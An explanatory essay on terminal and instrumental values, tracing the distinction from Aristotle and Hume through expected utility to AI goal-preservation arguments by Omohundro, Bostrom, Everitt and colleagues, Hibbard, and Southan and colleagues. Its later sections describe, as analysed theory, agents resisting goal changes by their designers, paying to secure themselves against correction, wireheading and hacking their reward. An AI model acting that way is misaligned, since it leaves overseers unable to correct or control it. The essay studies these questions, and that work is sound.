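# Terminal and instrumental values, and whether a mind's values can be changed from outside

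## Terminal values, instrumental values and the ways to change them

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something an agent wants because of what it expects that thing to lead to. An agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what it wants, which can be a person, an animal or a machine. Most people value freedom from pain terminally and aspirin instrumentally, so they would lose interest in aspirin if it stopped working. Philosophers have drawn this distinction since antiquity, decision theorists build it into their account of rational choice, and writers on advanced AI rely on it when they ask what a machine would do if someone tried to change its goals. The question underlying all three literatures is whether an outside party can change an agent's terminal values without the agent losing something it cares about. This is hard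 to answer partly because "change" and "lose" can each mean several things.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who wants chocolate. The supermarket that sells it is a mile's drive south, so they put their car keys in their pocket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. They immediately stop wanting to have the keys, open the car door and drive south, without any struggle, and they take the keys back out of their pocket. They still want chocolate, so they order a chocolate pizza.

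Terminal and instrumental values are easy to confuse in English because we use the same verb for both, as in "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin". The philosophical term "intrinsic value" adds to the confusion. It usually means the goodness a thing has for its own sake, whereas a terminal value is a fact about what an agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) surveys the long debate over which things have intrinsic value. If a miser wants money for its own sake, money is one of his terminal values, whether or not it is good for its own sake.

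### Aristotle and Hume

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, arranged ends in a hierarchy. Bridle-making serves riding, riding in wartime serves strategy, and strategy aims at victory. He argued that such chains must stop, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on for ever and desire would be "empty and vain". So people must desire something for its own sake, which he took to be happiness. The regress argument shows only that each chain ends somewhere, not that they all end in the same place, and Aristotle allowed that there might be more than one such end. He also recognised that people can value a thing both for itself and for the sake of something else. They choose honour, pleasure and virtue for the sake of happiness, but would choose them even if nothing followed.

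David Hume described the same regress in the eighteenth century, using the example of a man who exercises. The man says he exercises to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but he cannot say why he hates pain. Hume concluded in *Concerning Moral Sentiment* that reason can never account for ultimate ends. In an earlier work, *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he had argued that reason deals only with truth and falsehood, and that a desire cannot be true or false because it is not a copy of anything. He held that a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, either that some object exists or that some means will work. This argument is behind his remark that reason is the "slave of the passions".

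Hume's account of means there fits the chocolate case exactly. He wrote that willing a means is "only secondary", and that he becomes indifferent to it once he discovers that it will not produce the end. If he is right, argument can change an agent's instrumental values but not its terminal ones, so an outsider would need some other method to change those. Many philosophers disagree and hold that people can revise their ends for good reasons.

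### Utility and expected utility

Decision theory states the distinction in numbers. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. In the account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, outcomes are the objects of non-instrumental preference and acts are the objects of instrumental preference. An act gets its value from the outcomes it might produce, each weighted by its probability:

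EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

Here EU(A) is the expected utility of act A, U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Yudkowsky applies the formula to the sister with pneumonia. If her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and her chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without, then giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. U represents terminal values, while instrumental values depend on the probabilities. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, but would still value the sister's life just as much.

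The formalism assigns a number to each complete course of events, so "the sister recovers and the Earth is fine" and "the sister recovers and the Earth is gone" are separate outcomes with their own numbers. Her life is still a term in the score, but other terms can outweigh it. This answers the objection that saving her also looks conditional on consequences, since nobody would do it if her survival somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth.

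Suppose the chocolate is worth 10, the probability of getting it at the shop is 0.9, and the petrol and bother of driving there subtract 2. The drive is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, compared with 0 for staying at home. If the driver learns that the shop is closed, the probability falls to 0 and the drive is worth 0 × 10 − 2 = −2. The new belief has changed the drive's instrumental value, while the chocolate's terminal value is still 10.

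Instrumental values do not add up the way terminal ones can. Before the news, the driver had to pick up the keys, open the car door, get in and drive off to make a trip worth 7. Each step was worth 7 to her, because skipping any one of them would have left her at home with 0. The four values add up to 28, but that total counts the same chocolate four times, and the most she could expect from the trip was 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point with a chain in which A is good because of B, B because of C, and so on to Z, which is good for its own sake. Only Z contributes value to the world, so no value would be lost if a shorter route from A to Z skipped half the steps.

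Terminal values can also be double-counted. The same entry gives the example of a whole made of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. The total is 60, but anyone who also counts the pairs (worth 30, 40 and 50) as separate parts gets 180. Counting each basic good only once avoids this error for terminal values, but instrumental values have to be left out of the total altogether.

That fits Yudkowsky's description of instrumental value as a planning shortcut. A planner who knows that being in the car usually leads to being at the shop can aim at being in the car, without working out every consequence again. The shortcut has limits. Someone who needs to get into a car won't rip the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would achieve the subgoal. Instrumental goals in a mind that works well last only as long as they are useful, according to *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*,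 a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Three ways to change what an agent pursues

Suppose a neighbour wants to stop the driver from going out to get chocolate. He can give her information, change her incentives, or alter her taste for chocolate. Suppose also that she could order from a pizza service that is certain to deliver chocolate at a cost of 4. Ordering in is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, slightly less than driving.

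Information changes the probabilities she assigns. When the neighbour tells her that the shop is closed, the value of the drive drops to −2, and she orders the pizza. Hume gives the same kind of example with fruit. He longs for it because he believes it tastes excellent, and he stops when someone convinces him that it does not. A lie from the neighbour would have the same effect for as long as she believed it. It could do her a lot of harm, since she would be choosing on false beliefs, but it would not change her terminal values.

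Incentives work on what follows from an act. The neighbour puts a toll on the road, and paying it is as bad for her as losing 8. The drive is now worth 7 − 8 = −1, and again she orders the pizza. The toll moves her only because she already cares about things that money buys. Her utility function gives every outcome the number it gave before, and driving now leads to a worse one. (A toll that also dulled her taste for chocolate would be doing a second job, and that one would belong in the next paragraph.)

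Changing the terminal value means changing the utility function itself. Suppose the neighbour gives her a drug that cuts the value of chocolate from 10 to 1. The drive is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, so she doesn't go, just as she didn't after the news or the toll. But the pizza is now worth 1 − 4 = −3, so she doesn't order it either.

| | Chocolate | Driving | Ordering pizza | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
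| Before | 10 | 7 | 6 | drives |
| Shop is closed | 10 | −2 | 6 | orders pizza |
| Toll of 8 | 10 | −1 | 6 | orders pizza |
| Taste altered | 1 | −1.1 | −3 | stays at home |

Someone who watched only the road could not tell the last three rows apart. They would also have to see whether the agent looks for another way to get the pizza, which it does if its terminal values are intact but not if they have changed.

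The alteration can be less crude than this one, and need not even reorder the agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She most prefers being dry and unburdened, then being dry with an umbrella, then being wet. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The only relevant difference is that the middle outcome has moved from halfway between the worst and the best to a third of the way up. A small shift in how much things matter relative to each other is also a change of terminal values, and could be very hard to notice.

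Dolan and colleagues (2012), in *Influencing behaviour*, describe information and incentives as the usual route to behaviour change in economics and psychology, and call this an attempt to "change minds". In this report's terms, it leaves people's terminal values unchanged. They contrast this approach with changing the context in which people act, where much of the effect is automatic. For example, moving the chocolate away from the till may change what a shopper does without changing what she believes or wants.

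An outsider often can't tell whether a value is terminal or instrumental. Someone who campaigns to ban guns may say that the aim is to reduce crime, and it can take a moment to see that reducing crime is itself a means to protecting lives. Yudkowsky thinks people do not know their own terminal values and can work them out only by error-prone methods, such as asking whether they would still do X if Y were the case. People can also mistake a machine's instrumental goal for a deep drive. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* points out that a robot sent for coffee would step out of the way of a truck with no fear of death or survival instinct, because it could not deliver the coffee if it were crushed. If being crushed were somehow the best way to get the coffee delivered, the robot might go under the truck more readily than a person would. Some philosophers doubt that real minds have any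 fixed line between the two kinds of value.

Where the distinction between terminal and instrumental values holds, information and incentives raise no special puzzle about lost values. People may object to lies and tolls, but not because these replace what they care about. The dispute is over the neighbour's drug, which could change a person's terminal values.

### What an agent might lose

The stakes are clearer with a mother who cares about her son than with chocolate. An outsider offers to make her indifferent to him, and perfectly cheerful about it. Saying that she would lose by this could mean at least four different things.

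One is that she would stop looking after her son and he would probably fare worse, so less of what she now values would come about. Her cheerfulness would not make up for this, because she values his welfare, not her belief that he is well. Yudkowsky argues this point against a philosopher who claims that people care only about their own states of mind. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck has no later state of mind to enjoy, and she made that choice so that he would live. Changing her values would be a loss when judged by her current values, meaning the utility function she has when she decides, applied even to times when she will have a different one. Nothing would be lost when judged by the values she would have afterwards. The argument that agents will resist changes to their goals relies on judging the change by their current values.

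Someone could mean instead that accepting the offer would break a rule of rationality. The least controversial rules concern means. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, says that people are instrumentally rational when they take necessary and effective means to their ends, and irrational when they fail to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a stricter test, on which a person is incoherent if she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. It also separates coherence from what a person has reason to do. A madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who intends to press the button that will start it, is entirely coherent, but on theories that tie reasons to what is independently valuable, he presumably ought not to press it. So the charge that the mother would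 be irrational could mean either that her attitudes would clash with one another or that she would be acting against good reasons.

If the outsider also guarantees her son's safety and happiness for life, he no longer needs her care, which removes most of the loss to him. She may still refuse, because she may want to be someone who loves her son, apart from anything the love does for him. This is a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have, and the offer would frustrate it. Not every agent has such a desire. A machine whose utility function counted only pieces of chocolate would value being a chocolate-lover only for the chocolate this brought in.

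Finally, the outsider might change the woman's values overnight without asking her. Even if her son were provided for and she had never thought about what kind of mother she wanted to be, many people would say that he had wronged her, because her values were not his to change. This moral complaint is about how he treated her and does not depend on her ending up worse off. If she had understood the offer and freely accepted it, her complaint against him would be much weaker, even if her son suffered.

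The main views on value change answer different questions on this list. The case for goal preservation, an agent's tendency to keep its terminal values from being changed, concerns how much of what the agent now values will come about. The reply that rationality permits giving up a goal concerns what the rules of rationality allow, so someone could consistently accept both. Arguments about identity concern what an agent values in itself, and arguments about consent concern whether someone has wronged it. The view that ends can be revised for good reasons complicates the first question most, because if the mother's present values could be mistaken, it is no longer obvious that she should mind a loss as measured by those values.

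## The view that losing a terminal value is a loss to the agent

The best-known argument that an agent loses by having its terminal values changed is that the change would have consequences that are bad by its current values. Yudkowsky popularised it with a story about Gandhi, who does not want anyone to die and so refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. *Will an AI's utility function change over time?*, an introductory article, explains that the pill would lead him to murder people, which is a terrible result by his current values. He would be quite satisfied with that result after taking the pill, but he has to decide beforehand.

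On this view, an agent with terminal values usually cares how the future turns out. The future depends partly on what the agent does later, which depends on the values it has by then. So if it keeps its present values, more of what it now values will probably come about. Because it judges its options by its current values, this gives it a reason to keep them.

Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill is instrumental. He doesn't need to value his own pacifism, as long as he cares whether people die. If he were about to spend the rest of his life alone on an island, the argument would give him no reason to refuse. He might still refuse because the idea of wanting to kill disgusts him, but that would be a second-order desire, which the argument doesn't require.

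The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called this tendency goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will*. He listed it with survival, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as things that almost any intelligent agent would find useful, whatever it ultimately wanted. He applied the argument only to final goals, his term for terminal values, because an agent will drop a subgoal as soon as it learns of a better way to reach its final goals. He also thought that keeping one's goals is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive. People find this odd because most of them value survival for its own sake, but a program that can copy itself has less reason to keep any particular copy running, as long as something goes on pursuing its goals.

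### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had reached the same conclusion a few years earlier by thinking about machines that improve themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that almost all such systems would come to protect their utility functions from modification. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

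Omohundro argued in a conference presentation, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that a capable machine has a strong reason to rewrite itself, because making its algorithms faster would improve its performance from then on. But a rewrite that subtly altered its goals would make it behave badly from then on, as judged by its current goals. It therefore has reason to study its own workings before changing them, and to write down its goals clearly so that later versions will make their own changes in the service of the same goals. He gave the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would stop collecting them and actively work against everything it had wanted.

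This argument applies only if the machine has something like a utility function. Omohundro based his case for that on a theorem from economics, which he took to show that an agent must either act as if it were maximising expected utility or be open to exploitation. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could drive in circles for ever, using up petrol without ending up better off by their own preferences. Rivals can profit from such inconsistencies, and Omohundro expected a machine that examined its own design to remove them before rivals could exploit them.

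That is probably the weakest part of his case. Bostrom noted that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, and that making its beliefs coherent takes effort it could use elsewhere. The same seems true of incoherent preferences. A machine with incoherent goals might keep them for a long time, and it is less clear what such a machine would be protecting. The four-step argument still applies to any goals it holds stably.

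### The price of a change

Suppose an agent values only the number of paperclips in the world. It makes 10 a day and will run for 10 days, so it will make 100 if nobody interferes. At the end of the first day, an outsider offers to replace its goal with a love of stamps. After the change, it would make no more paperclips, and the total would be 10. Judged by the agent's current values, the change would be a loss of 90 paperclips. The stamps it would then collect have no value by that standard, however much it would enjoy them.

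Now suppose the outsider also promises to make 90 paperclips that would not otherwise exist if the agent's goal is changed. There will be 100 paperclips either way, so the agent has no reason to object. If the outsider offers 91, the agent will prefer to become a stamp-collector. The argument therefore implies that the agent will resist a change to its goal only if the change would result in fewer paperclips.

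The number of paperclips the outsider must promise depends on the agent and its circumstances. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that he will cheat, he has to promise 100, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. An agent that cares less about later days would accept fewer. If it gives each day nine-tenths of the weight of the day before, it would accept about 55 paperclips delivered on the first day. A myopic agent, which gives later days no weight at all, would allow the change without being promised any. The number also falls if another machine is ready to take over the paperclip work, since that machine would serve the agent's goal equally well.

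Some agents would be much harder to compensate. If this one valued only the paperclips it made itself, the outsider's 90 would be worthless to it. Omohundro's favourite example, a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible, is similar, because other players' wins would not make up for the loss of its own. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he wrote that the robot would resist even a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

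A threat, like a payment, can give an agent a reason to accept a change to its goal. Suppose the outsider will switch the paperclip agent off after the first day unless it gives up its goal. The agent will make only 10 paperclips whether it keeps the goal or gives it up. It would therefore welcome a compromise under which it spent half its time on stamps, because it would make 5 paperclips a day for nine more days, for a total of 55. Omohundro similarly argued that a defeated military system would rather have its enemies rewrite some of its goals than destroy it, and that a criminal one might agree to "rehabilitation" to avoid confinement. He also thought that a very poor system might accept money to start caring about a marketer's products.

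In these cases the agent still judges by its current values. It accepts the new goal because that is now the best way to serve the old one. Gandhi might accept the pill too, if he cared only about the number of deaths. Taking it would serve that value if someone would reliably save a thousand people in return and he would go on to kill fewer than a thousand. Many people will feel that Gandhi should still refuse. If so, they think that he also values something else, such as not being a killer himself, and the offer would have to outweigh that as well.

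### When an agent would change its own goals

Bostrom listed four kinds of situation in which an agent might choose to change its final goals. One is social signalling. Suppose that a supplier will give the paperclip agent enough wire for 150 extra paperclips if it promises to do a job that will reduce its output by 40. An agent that cares only about paperclips will break its promise once the wire has arrived, and the supplier knows this, so there is no deal. If the agent can adopt keeping its word as a final goal, and let the supplier check that it has done so, the deal can go ahead and the agent makes a net gain of 110 paperclips.

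Omohundro described a more aggressive version of this, crediting it to Carl Shulman. An agent could add to its utility function a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even if doing so would badly harm the agent itself, and then show potential attackers the change. With luck, it would never have to act on the new desire.

Bostrom treats separately the case in which other people have preferences about the agent's goals. If the agent cares about pleasing or annoying them, it has a reason to change its goals accordingly.

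A third possibility is that the agent's final goals are partly about its own goals. Bostrom's example is someone who wants to become a person motivated by compassion. For this person, changing one value is a direct way to satisfy another. Omohundro gives a deliberately absurd example of a utility function that counts how long zero has been stored in the memory location that holds the function itself. A machine with that function would do best by erasing it, but nobody is likely to build such a machine.

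Finally, storing goals takes up memory. Suppose part of the paperclip agent's utility function covers an emergency that has a 1 in 100 chance of happening. Keeping that part would gain the agent 50 paperclips in the emergency, or half a paperclip on average. If the agent could use the same memory to make 2 paperclips, it should delete that part. Omohundro thought this would rarely matter in practice.

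This view is harder to apply to people. Bostrom observed that we often seem happy to let our values drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are. We also sometimes change them on purpose. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggested that such a person may already want to become someone who cares about another individual in this way, or may want the experience and social role of being a parent, which require that love. Both explanations are plausible, but if we can always credit a person with some earlier value that the change served, no willing change of values could count against the view. The view makes firmer predictions about a machine whose utility function we can write down.

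### A model in which an agent can choose its next utility function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument and looked for situations in which it fails. They started from a standard model in which an agent and its environment take turns. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation, or percept, eₜ. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The agent's beliefs give a probability to each percept that might follow an action.

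In this model the utility function u gives the history a number between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent adds up the numbers it expects in the future and shrinks each of them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The value of taking action a after history h is then

Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ × V(h′)]

where h′ is the history once the action and the next percept have been added to it, V(h′) is the value of carrying on from there under the agent's policy, and E stands for the average over possible percepts, weighted by their probability.

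Everitt and colleagues then let the agent alter itself. Each action now has two parts, aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁), where ǎₜ acts on the world, for example by moving a knight, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can keep its current utility function by choosing uₜ₊₁ = uₜ, or switch to any other function in the set at any step without penalty. This is far more control than a real machine would have. Everitt and colleagues assume it deliberately, because an agent that would leave its goals alone with this much power would also do so with less.

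They also studied a version in which the action picks the agent's next policy instead of its next utility function. In both versions, they measured the agent's performance by its original utility function, u₁, which they assumed captures what its designers wanted.

Their running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function is the latest reward. The agent then discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always gives the value 1, so it would never need to win another game.

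### Three ways of scoring the future

Whether the agent types the command depends on how it works out the value of doing so. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, each of which maximises a different sum:

Hedonistic: E_fixed[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₖ₊₁(hₖ)]

Ignorant: E_fixed[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ)]

Realistic: E_real[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ)]

The sums run over every step k from the present step t onwards, and hₖ is the history up to step k, without any record of modifications. The formulas differ in the utility function they use and in the label on E. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, uₖ₊₁, while the other two agents score every step with their current one, uₜ. The label on E shows how the agent predicts its own behaviour. Under E_fixed, it assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. Under E_real, it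 takes into account that a modified agent will act differently.

Suppose the paperclip agent's production scores 0.8 each day, without discounting. On the first day, the agent can switch to a utility function that scores every day as 1. It would then have no reason to make paperclips and would sit idle.

| Kind of agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
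| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | switches |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent expects ten perfect days. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to go on making paperclips after the switch, so it sees no difference. The realistic agent foresees nine idle days and judges them as an agent that values paperclips would.

### The three theorems

Everitt and colleagues prove that these results are general. Their Theorem 14 concerns hedonistic agents. Such an agent can score at most 1 per step, so its total can never exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Switching to the function that always returns 1 achieves this maximum, so no other policy can beat it. After the switch, the agent's actions in the world don't affect its score, so it might do anything. Everitt and colleagues worry most about a machine that cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect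 score, since that could be hard to stop. Better foresight would not deter a hedonistic agent from switching, because the theorem holds even if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave afterward.

Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself. If two plans differ only in that one includes a modification at some step, the action in the world is the same, so the agent expects the same percepts. It scores them with the same utility function. It also expects to take the same later actions, because it ignores the effect of the modification. The two plans therefore have the same expected utility, and the agent might choose either. It has no wish to change its goals, but it could easily do so by accident. The paper's examples of self-modification include a Mars rover that damages its own computer by driving into a rock.

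Theorem 16 is the result that supports Omohundro. If a realistic agent starts out with an optimal policy, every policy that it later adopts will also act optimally by its original standard. In symbols,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

for every history h that the agent actually reaches. Here π₁ is the original policy, πₜ is whichever policy is in force at step t, and Q₁ is the realistic value as measured by u₁.

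The proof is by induction. The original policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy at step t is also optimal, and the agent is considering a successor that would make a mistake after some possible percept. The successor would do worse than the original policy after that percept and no better after any other. Because the agent assigns every percept a nonzero probability, the mistake lowers the successor's expected value. The agent could do better by taking the same action and choosing the original policy as its successor. An optimal policy would therefore never choose the faulty successor, so the next policy must also be optimal, and so must every later one.

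If the chess agent is realistic, it will find the bug and leave it alone. It predicts that a future self with a permanent score of 1 would have no reason to play well, and it judges the resulting losses by its current utility function. It therefore doesn't need a rule against modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a rule against all self-modification would also ban useful changes, such as one that made the agent choose the same moves faster.

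Theorem 16 is less surprising than it may look, because Everitt and colleagues define realistic agents as ones that maximise the original utility with correct foresight. They admit that the good performance of these agents is therefore "nearly tautological". The proof adds that they remain realistic. It does not show that an intelligent agent must be realistic. A hedonistic agent could be just as clever, and Everitt and colleagues think that agents built to maximise reward at each step have the hedonistic incentive. So Omohundro's conclusion depends on how an agent scores the future, which intelligence alone does not settle. Philosophers who hold that rationality permits an agent to give up a goal deny that it must score the future by its original utility.

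### Rules for accepting a rewrite

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already proved a narrower result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). In his model, each policy picks both an action and the policy to use next, and the agent chooses the pair with the highest value. He assumed that the discount factor stays constant, that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under these conditions, the agent never changes its policy.

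He proved this by contradiction. If a different policy were strictly better than the agent's own at some point, it would still have to be better after some observation. But the agent's own policy by definition picks the best available action and successor at that point too, so no other policy can be better.

Hibbard's result depends heavily on his requirement that a modification be a strict improvement. He thought the requirement reasonable because a rewrite that gains nothing isn't worth the trouble. But Everitt and colleagues point out that his result holds even for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees every modification as a tie, so a rule against changing when there is a tie would preserve its goals even if it didn't understand why they matter. Without the rule, it could change into anything. Under Theorem 16, a realistic agent can break ties in any way and still never make a harmful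 change.

The same requirement appears in the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It may do so only after proving that the new version will have a strictly higher expected utility. Hibbard quotes Schmidhuber as saying that the machine can rewrite even its utility function, but only if it first proves that the rewrite is useful according to its present utility function.

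Schmidhuber's rule allows for Bostrom's exceptions, whereas Hibbard's theorem describes a setting in which no rewrite ever passes the test. A Gödel machine that valued paperclips would reject an offer of 90 extra ones, because it would gain nothing, and accept 91 if it could prove that the deal raised the expected number of paperclips. It would not have to prove that the outsider was honest, since a large enough offer from someone who is only probably honest also raises that number. But the need for proof makes it more cautious than an agent that goes by expected utility alone, because it would have to turn down any good offer that it could not prove was good. It is also difficult to determine what a machine can prove about its own successors.

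None of this prevents the agent from learning. Hibbard notes that his theorem might seem to forbid an agent from adopting more accurate beliefs, because a new way of predicting the world could look bad when judged by the old one. He replies that agents in his model already improve their beliefs using past observations, whereas they evaluate a new utility function by predicting the consequences of adopting it.

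### What the model leaves out

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. A real machine would have to learn this, and until then it would be partly in the position of the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues describe relaxing this assumption as an important next step.

The guarantee also covers only the path that the agent takes. A modified chess agent might be unable to play well from an opening that it never chooses. This does it no harm as long as it chooses its own moves, so it has no reason to avoid such a modification. But if a hardware fault or another person played that opening for it, it could lose badly.

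The theorem also assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the next percept depend on modifications. The agent can't value having a certain goal for its own sake, and others can notice and respond to a change of goal only through what the agent later does. Storing a utility function takes no resources. These conditions rule out all four of Bostrom's exceptions. They also rule out an outsider who pays for a change, because the payment depends on the modification itself. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent will not give up its goals in any harmful way when nobody is offering anything for them, which is consistent with the claim that an agent would accept a change for a large enough payment.

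An agent can also keep its utility function and still defeat its designers' purpose. The chess agent's original function counts rewards, so the agent might hack the chess program to reward lost games. Omohundro similarly pointed out that a robot whose goal is to maximise the number in an internal register of games won could increase that number without playing. He thought the solution was to define the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. Most of Hibbard's paper is about how to do that for an agent that has to learn what the world is like.

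The model's most important omission is that it doesn't let anyone other than the agent change the agent. Everitt and colleagues refer readers to Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) for a model in which the environment can alter the agent. In that setting, an agent can't keep its goals safe just by choosing its successor sensibly, because something else may overrule that choice. It also has to consider how its actions affect the chance that someone will change it.

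The paperclip agent can use the same arithmetic to work out how much to give up to protect its goal. Suppose it expects an outsider to try to change its goal after the first day, with an even chance of success. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 paperclips. If it can make itself completely secure, it can expect 100 minus the paperclips it gives up to do so. It should therefore be willing to give up as many as 45 paperclips for complete security. Omohundro predicted that machines would protect themselves, for instance by keeping spare copies of their data and learning to detect deception.

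The calculation is the same if the outsider is the designer, trying to correct a mistake in the original goal. Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent would resist. They expect a similar problem if the designers plan to refine the utility function as the agent learns more, because the agent would want to modify itself to stop learning. Some researchers have tried to remove the resistance by building compensation into the utility function, so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not anyone changes its goal.

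## The view that rationality does not forbid giving up a goal

A realistic agent keeps its goal because it scores its whole future by the values it has now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent would not be instrumentally irrational if it gave its goal up. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an agent can be perfectly rational in keeping it for that reason. But they argue that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the old goal by the time it stops pursuing it.

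This view opposes Omohundro's and Bostrom's claim that almost any intelligent agent will protect its goals, whatever they are. That claim relies only on means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends. Appealing to ends-rationality, which is choosing or revising one's ends for reasons, would make it too easy to show that an agent can rationally give up a goal, since an agent that reconsidered its ends could obviously settle on new ones. A machine whose programmers had locked its goal in place would not show that rationality forbids giving up a goal, because it would have to keep the goal whether or not keeping it was rational.

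### Marian's wall

Suppose Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take her Monday and Tuesday. She knows that unless she presses a button on Monday, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. She paints all Monday and doesn't press the button. On Tuesday she no longer cares about the wall, so she goes fishing.

Southan and colleagues argue that Marian is never instrumentally irrational. On Monday she had the goal and worked towards it. On Tuesday she did nothing for it, but by then she had given it up and had no more reason to pick up a brush than a passer-by.

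Southan and colleagues consider what they call the delay objection, that Marian was irrational on Monday when she didn't press the button. They agree that an agent must normally act now to secure the means it will need later. If Marian needs a ladder on Tuesday and the shop is open only on Monday, she would be irrational not to buy one. But they treat keeping the goal itself as an exception. If she didn't buy the ladder, she would have a goal on Tuesday that she couldn't achieve, whereas losing the goal would leave her with nothing to fail at. They say means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal that it won't have when the failure comes.

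Critics answer that someone is instrumentally irrational when she neglects a means that she believes her end requires. This is different from failing to achieve the end, since people can do everything right and still fail through bad luck. On Monday evening Marian wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she still has the goal on Tuesday. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it, just as buying the ladder is. She is irrational when she decides not to press, whatever happens on Tuesday.

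The reasoning behind the exception also seems to excuse irrational behavior. Suppose Marian expects to die on Monday night and wants her sister to have her house. Her sister will get it only if Marian signs a will, but Marian doesn't bother. By Tuesday she is dead and has no goals, so she never fails at a goal while she has it, yet she was surely irrational not to sign. Southan and colleagues could say that their exception applies only when the missing means is the goal itself. But then they would need another explanation of why goals are special, because neither the button case nor the will case involves a later failure.

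### Which goal keeps the score

Some of the disagreement comes from different ways of counting. Suppose Marian can paint 10 square metres a day, and the wall measures 20 square metres. If she adds up future outcomes by the values she holds on Monday, pressing the button scores 20 and not pressing it scores 10, because Tuesday's fish have no value under Monday's goal.

A hedonistic agent would instead judge Tuesday by the goal she has on Tuesday. If a full day's success at any goal is worth 10, Marian gets 20 by pressing, and also 20 by not pressing if she catches all the fish she wants. If fishing were easier than painting, she would do better by giving up the old goal.

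Southan and colleagues claim that the change leaves none of Marian's goals unsatisfied, not that she gains any satisfaction from it. In a smaller example from the same debate, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She has failed once by the standard of the goal she abandoned, but she has never failed at a goal that she had at the time.

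| What Marian counts | If she presses | If she doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Square metres painted, by Monday's goal | 20 | 10 |
| Each day's success, by that day's goal | 20 | 20, with a good catch |
| Failures at a goal she has at the time | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a tie, so it gives her no reason to press the button or to avoid it. An ignorant agent would also see a tie, but only because it wrongly expects to go on painting. Marian foresees that the wall will be left unfinished, but she doesn't count that against pressing the button.

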